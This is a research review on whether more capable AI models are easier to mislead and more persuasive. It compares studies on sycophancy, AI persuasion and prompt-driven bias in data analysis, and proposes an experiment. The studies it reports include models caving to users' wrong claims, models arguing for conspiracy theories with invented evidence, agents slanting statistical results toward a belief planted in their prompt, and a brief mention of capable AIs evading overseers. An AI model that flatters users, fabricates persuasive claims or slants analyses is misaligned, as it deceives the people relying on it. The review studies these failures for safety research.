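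Wording and subject can matter as much as the choice of model, so a single figure for how often "a 2026 model" is misled would mean very little. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images. GPT-5.4 Mini gave in to a wrong view 78.9% of the time when it was presented as a plain statement, but 30.3% when it was presented as a belief. Grok 4.2 with reasoning gave in on 74.3% of questions about pathology images, but on 4.3% of questions from a test of social stereotypes.

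The effect of a wrong answer on a model also depends on the justification that comes with it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models with prompts that contained a wrong answer and a reason for it. Scores fell by 11% and 7% with two kinds of reason, and by 34% when the reason was a mistaken solution that a strong model had actually written. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at the exercises without these hints but were highly vulnerable to them, and resistance was only weakly related to reasoning ability. This seems to conflict with an earlier finding, cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

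### How often people accept the justification

The most direct evidence on acceptance comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In most conditions the assistant was GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

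Feedback helped only partly. Some participants learned after each of four conversations that the assistant had been wrong, yet it still persuaded them on the fifth question 61% of the time. They had been unsure about that question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. When the assistant had been right four times, it then persuaded 96% of the people it steered towards a false answer. This suggests that a model that is usually right may be the most convincing when it is wrong, though the 96% figure comes from only 24 people.

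These experiments used one model, so they can't show whether acceptance grows with capability. The best source on that question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The average effect was 9.4 points. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about half a point.

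But among models that companies had refined in their own ways, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points, more than twice the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. Telling a model to use facts and evidence, instead of just telling it to be persuasive, raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

We can use these figures for a rough version of the worked example. An extra 1.6 points on 9.4 is a 17% increase. If the acceptance rate for wrong answers grew in the same proportion, a model ten times larger would have a lower harm rate as long as its misled rate fell by at least 15%. GPT-4o answered 88% of Gostev's nonsense questions without clear pushback, and GPT-5.4 answered 52% that way, a relative drop of 41%. By this estimate, the newer model does less harm. The comparison is crude, though,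 because a shift in political opinion isn't the same as believing a wrong answer, and the two models may not differ tenfold in size.

Other research finds a closer link between capability and persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were much better at changing people's opinions, and advanced reasoning models were better still. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also think recent gains in capability have made models more persuasive. In two experiments with 19,145 people, models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an older model had only matched advertisements in a similar study. On immigration, the models raised support for a policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for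 a video advertisement.

But the models' persuasiveness tracked their developer more closely than their general ability. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but Claude had also come first in the earlier experiment. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, although it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on a difficult expert-level exam. Telling the models to use facts, which had worked so well in the UK, raised Claude's effect but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 points to 11.0.

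### Persuasive because there is more of it

Perkins's work on IQ left open whether longer lists of reasons are more convincing, but in conversations with AI they seem to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the topics and paid them to prepare, but the models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

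The models wrote about 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the 13 conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is good evidence that models win by supplying more material, and weaker evidence that they reason better about it. However, the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, and Chen et al. found no link between citing sources or numbers and changing minds.

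The extra claims aren't always true. In the 2025 experiments, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion, so falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people. The inaccuracy is probably a side effect of making more claims.

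People rarely notice inaccurate claims. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Most of the models' persuasive effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically about ten months later. The effect might not have time to fade in someone who talks to a chatbot every day, but nobody has tested that.

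### When the model won't argue the case

A more persuasive model does less harm if it refuses to argue for false conclusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it, so arguing for the truth was not clearly more persuasive.

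In the last experiment, the researchers compared four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the conspiracy.

| Model | Argued for the conspiracy | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
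| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy instead, so people believed it less afterward. Of the three models that mostly complied, the one that used the fewest false claims persuaded people the most. The models' order is also nearly the reverse of their order on the nonsense test, in which Anthropic's models did best and OpenAI's did much worse. Spotting a meaningless question and refusing to argue for a false theory are evidently separate abilities.

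When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of a conspiracy fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against one hardly changed. The drop happened partly because the model, when it had to stick to facts, sometimes argued against the conspiracy instead. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model had chosen and arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would miss.

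### Warning the reader

The acceptance rate also depends on the reader. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, resisted the assistant best. Capability may matter in the same way when the reader is a model, since Howe and Carroll found that justifications that swayed a small model rarely swayed a larger one.

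A warning about bias can also make people harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans were asked to discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The conversation reduced their belief by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 for people who had read nothing, a 28% smaller effect (range 16% to 40%). The warning also lowered the share who dropped the misconception completely from 34.4% to 22.1%.

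People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, much as theories of motivated reasoning would predict. But ChatGPT had been instructed to be truthful and was arguing for what most economists believe, so the warning made people more resistant to good arguments. The experiment didn't test whether it would make them equally resistant to bad ones.

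## Does the human finding carry over to AI systems?

The motivated numeracy effect would be weak evidence about AI systems even if it had replicated reliably. The worry about AI depends on the claim that better reasoners write more convincing justifications, but participants in the handgun experiment didn't write justifications. Experiments on AI models are more useful. A short prompt can make a model favour a conclusion, and expert reviewers often find nothing wrong with the result, but there is little evidence that stronger models are easier to steer.

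### The argument and its gap

One can set out the step from people to AI as an argument:

1. Greater reasoning skill makes it easier to write good justifications for a conclusion settled on other grounds.
2. Training, an instruction or an attacker can give an AI system a conclusion to favour.
3. Readers judge a conclusion partly by the quality of the reasons for it.
4. So stronger AI systems are easier to exploit, or do more harm when someone exploits them.

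The conclusion combines two claims, that stronger systems are easier to exploit (the misled rate) and that they do more harm when exploited (the acceptance rate). The premises support only the second. A brilliant barrister can make a better case for a guilty client than a mediocre barrister can, but that doesn't make her easier to bribe. The first claim also requires the assumption that being good at justifying a conclusion makes a system more likely to adopt it.

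### Who has made the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued that reasoning skill can strengthen rationalization in people in his April 2007 post *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He had told his mother that experts who say they are 99% sure are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should be just as sceptical of herself, but she replied that she would use the statistic all the time. An acquaintance of his learned that experts are overconfident, dismissed their forecasts, and then trusted an elaborate forecast of his own.

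Yudkowsky argues that clever people often go wrong because they have "too much ready ammunition". He cites Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable people are more biased, and says he now tries never to mention overconfidence without first explaining how people use knowledge of this bias one-sidedly.

Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention AI, and its evidence is a few anecdotes and one study. It is also about knowledge of biases, and someone who knows a list of biases can find an objection to almost any opinion. A reader commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a later discussion thread, struggled to imagine using mathematics the same way. Language models acquire both kinds of knowledge as they improve, so Yudkowsky's point may apply to them better than the numeracy result does.

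Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, makes the argument about AI by assuming that to follow a wrong hint, a model must build a plausible path from the problem to the hinted answer, which is itself a reasoning task. Weak models should therefore resist wrong hints on hard problems, because they can't build the path.

One test used school mathematics problems, with an added message in which the user claimed to have calculated the answer and gave a wrong number. On 100 hard problems, the weak GPT-3.5 never gave the user's number, while the much stronger GPT-5.1 gave it 8 times. On 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave it 24% of the time, and the stronger models did so less often.

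The results fit Chang's explanation, but his account of the failures counts against it. He reports that the stronger models often worked out the correct value, recognized that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hinted number anyway. Anyone reading the working would see the contradiction, so it isn't a persuasive rationalization. Copying a number also takes no skill, and GPT-3.5 may simply have lost track of the hint in a long problem.

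The comparison is also small, with two models from different generations and eight cases. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01), but it gives the same figures, so it isn't a second test. GPT-5.1 solved 76% of the hard problems and GPT-3.5 only 43%, so a user would still have received far fewer wrong answers from GPT-5.1.

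### Which claim about people the argument needs

Discussions tend to confuse four claims about people. The argument depends on one of them, that skilled people write better arguments for their own side. The evidence for this claim, mainly Perkins's work on IQ, is only suggestive.

Even if congeniality bias grows with numeracy, that doesn't show that numeracy helps people rationalize, because selective checking could produce the same growth without anyone justifying anything. Leibo and colleagues write that Kahan's team found that numeracy can make rationalization easier by providing better tools for explaining away an unwelcome calculation, but the team's experiment could not have shown this.

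If bias in people grew with reasoning skill, that would be more relevant to whether stronger AI systems are easier to exploit, but most replications, including the largest, have not found this pattern.

### Giving a model something to believe

It is well established that factors other than the evidence can determine a model's conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin showed this with hints in multiple-choice questions, and preference training can have the same effect. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) went further by studying complete data analyses in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

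In one experiment, AI agents received real datasets and four questions on which human researchers disagree, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the question and a direction to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

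Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and agents with the opposite belief tended to report that it reduces support. For each percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points using the same data. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real relation to support for welfare, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

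In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents each found a slight negative effect of immigration, of nearly the same size, using a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and adjusted for them. The adjustment may well be good practice, but the agent that found the result welcome saw no need for it. This resembles the selective checking that might explain the handgun result.

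An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 reports, and 31 of 40 were passed by at least two of three human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training. They were asked whether a report contained a major error, not whether they believed it, and they often disagreed about which reports did. The reviewers may have been right to pass most of the reports, because a sound analysis can still mislead a reader who doesn't know that the agent ran 99 others. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone could run a hundred for under $170 and publish the one they liked best.

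This is good evidence that an agent's conclusion can come from its prompt, and decent evidence that expert readers won't notice. It doesn't show whether skill strengthens the effect, because Miao and colleagues didn't compare weak models with strong ones. They ran most of the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got similar gaps with GPT-5.4.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* comes a little closer to testing the effect of skill, with models as the readers. The wrong solutions that lowered other models' scores most were taken from the best model that had got each exercise wrong. But a strong model had already made these mistakes, so they may have been convincing because they were easy to make, not because they were well explained.

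### Where people and models differ

Kahan expects reasoning skill to help people on most questions, because few facts become signs of group membership. This reassurance doesn't extend to AI, because an attacker can try to push a system toward any conclusion, even on a topic that doesn't divide groups, such as antibiotics.

His suggestion that skilled people are better at noticing threats to their group doesn't extend to AI either, because a model whose instructions name the conclusion doesn't need skill to find out which answer to favour.

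Models also don't seem to have human-like group loyalty by default. Pate and colleagues assigned no identities and found little resemblance to human motivated reasoning, while the agents given a belief about immigration reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams. The tasks and models differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Models can acquire different kinds of deference at different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, trained only to predict text, to finished products. Every base model deferred to claims in its prompt and trusted sources in the same order as the finished models did. But the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every version with later training. More capable models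 might therefore defer less to claims in a prompt and still give in to a user who objects.

Comparing generations of models is different from comparing people at one time. Numerate and less numerate people differ in education and in what they read, but not by design, whereas successive models differ in size, data and what their developers deliberately trained them to do. If a newer model rejects more nonsense questions, it may be reasoning better, or its developer may have trained it to push back. One advantage of studying models is that researchers can change how much a model reasons while keeping everything else the same.

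Finally, the handgun question had two options, one of them right, whereas someone writing to persuade can choose which true facts to mention and in what order. A skilled writer therefore has much more room to slant the evidence than a skilled reader of tables. The human experiments may understate what a skilled reasoner can do for a bad cause as easily as they overstate it.

### Are stronger reasoners harder to mislead?

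The human data can also support the opposite conclusion, that stronger AI systems should be harder to mislead if they are like people in this respect. *Interpreting Politically-Charged Numerical Information* describes the natural expectation that numerate people will read unwelcome data more fairly than less numerate people do. Numerate people did read the tables more accurately on average, both in the original experiment and in the largest replication.

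Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument about AI in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine developers who train an AI to believe that the Earth is flat. This might work on a weak system. But the Earth's shape also affects how distant ships look on the horizon and how shadows fall, so a system good at noticing anomalies would eventually work out the truth. They don't find this reassuring, because they expect the same abilities to help an AI get around the people overseeing it.

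Their argument is strongest for facts that are connected to many others. The effect of a handgun ban in invented cities isn't connected to other facts, so a model can't infer it from other evidence. The argument is also about what an AI believes, which may differ from what it writes. A model that knows the Earth is round can still write a flat-Earth essay if a user asks, and knowing the objections may help it write a better one.

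The table experiments can't establish that stronger reasoners are harder to mislead either. Numeracy tests and tables of proportions require almost the same skill, so people who do well on one would be expected to do well on the other. This result is little evidence about how people handle arguments whose flaw isn't arithmetical. In the largest replication, numerate people were also as biased as less numerate people.

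The participants didn't face an opponent who adapted, either. Suppose a misleading prompt fools a weak model 40% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time (these numbers are invented). If an attacker tries ten different prompts on the strong model and their chances of success are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is the same as the chance of fooling the weak model with a single prompt.

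An experiment on models in Kraishan (2026), *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gives a more direct reason for doubt. Kraishan tested whether more reasoning makes models less susceptible to six well-known biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. He used 30 management decisions, each in a plain version and a version with an irrelevant feature added, and measured how far the feature moved the model's answer as a share of the answer scale. If a model's average answer moved from 4 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 11, the score was 0.2.

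Kraishan compared reasoning models from four developers with similar non-reasoning models, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Typical scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with at most a very small benefit from reasoning. Telling models to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though with so few problems this could be chance (*p* = 0.057).

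All of Kraishan's models date from 2025 or earlier, and having one model reason more isn't the same as using a more capable model. Most of the biases also ran in the opposite direction from the human ones, so the models weren't reproducing human mistakes. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a system that thinks longer will be harder to sway. Firm beliefs may not protect a model either. In the study of training stages, when a user objected and named an alternative, most models with later training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

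### An experiment that would test the analogy

Researchers could test the analogy by giving models of different strengths the same tables with different labels, and varying whether the instructions favour an answer. Ideally, the models would come from one developer's model family and share most of their training, and researchers would run each one with and without reasoning. They should also record how much reasoning each model actually does. Kraishan found that GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of text) whether he allowed it 1,024 or 8,192.

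The original handgun table would be a poor test for AI systems, because any recent model can probably compare two percentages and may have seen the answer in training. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some agents repeated published findings instead of analysing the data. Researchers would need new numbers and harder problems, such as analysing thousands of patient records in which only one way of adjusting for age is correct.

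They would also need many different problems. Kraishan's 12,350 model calls covered only 30 decisions, so he treated them as 30 independent observations.

Each problem would appear with neutral labels, and with political labels that make the correct answer agree or conflict with what the model already believes. The labels need careful wording because a model might react to a word instead of the result in the table. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models' stated positions shift towards the side that a politically loaded term suggests, even when the question is otherwise the same.

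The instructions could follow the five versions in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. One is neutral, one calls the hypothesis plausible, one calls it implausible, one asks for analyses that support it within normal practice, and one openly encourages the analyst to keep searching until something supports it. Researchers could then see whether a strong model resists subtle pressure but follows an explicit instruction.

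The researchers would measure accuracy by whether the model reports what the data show. To measure acceptance, they would show people the model's justification, but not its instructions, and ask whether they believe the conclusion. Stronger models make subtler errors, so comparing readers' reactions to each model's own mistakes would not separate the effect of good writing from the effect of subtler errors. A separate part of the experiment should therefore have every model argue for the same wrong answers, with refusals counted separately. Some justifications should also have a length limit, because models persuade partly by writing more.

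Paying readers would be the main expense. If each person judged one justification, detecting a 10-point difference in acceptance between a weak and a strong model's justifications would take about 780 people, by the same rough method as for the table experiments. Showing that skill increases the appeal of wrong answers more than that of right ones would take about 3,100.

The hypotheses make predictions about different measurements. The table shows what each one predicts as models become more capable.

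| Hypothesis | Gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers, neutral instructions | Extra wrong answers caused by slanted instructions | Readers who accept the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models show the motivated numeracy effect | Grows | No prediction | No prediction |
| Stronger models are easier to exploit | No prediction | Increase | No prediction |
| Stronger models do more harm once exploited | No prediction | No prediction | Increase |
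| Stronger models are harder to mislead | Shrinks | Decrease | No prediction |

The last two hypotheses could both be true, and researchers would then have to compare the models' harm rates. A result in the first column alone wouldn't show anything about exploitation, even if it closely resembled Kahan's graph.

Many real questions have no single correct analysis, so the researchers should repeat the experiment on one of those. They couldn't score accuracy, but they could use the m-value that Miao and colleagues propose, which is the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Miao and colleagues estimate it by having agents run many analyses.

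Among human teams that studied immigration, 13.5% of results fell in the most extreme 5% of what reasonable analyses would produce. If the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random, about 5% would have. If skill helps a model rationalize, we would expect stronger models to report more extreme results than weaker ones under slanted instructions, and expert reviewers to approve those results just as often.
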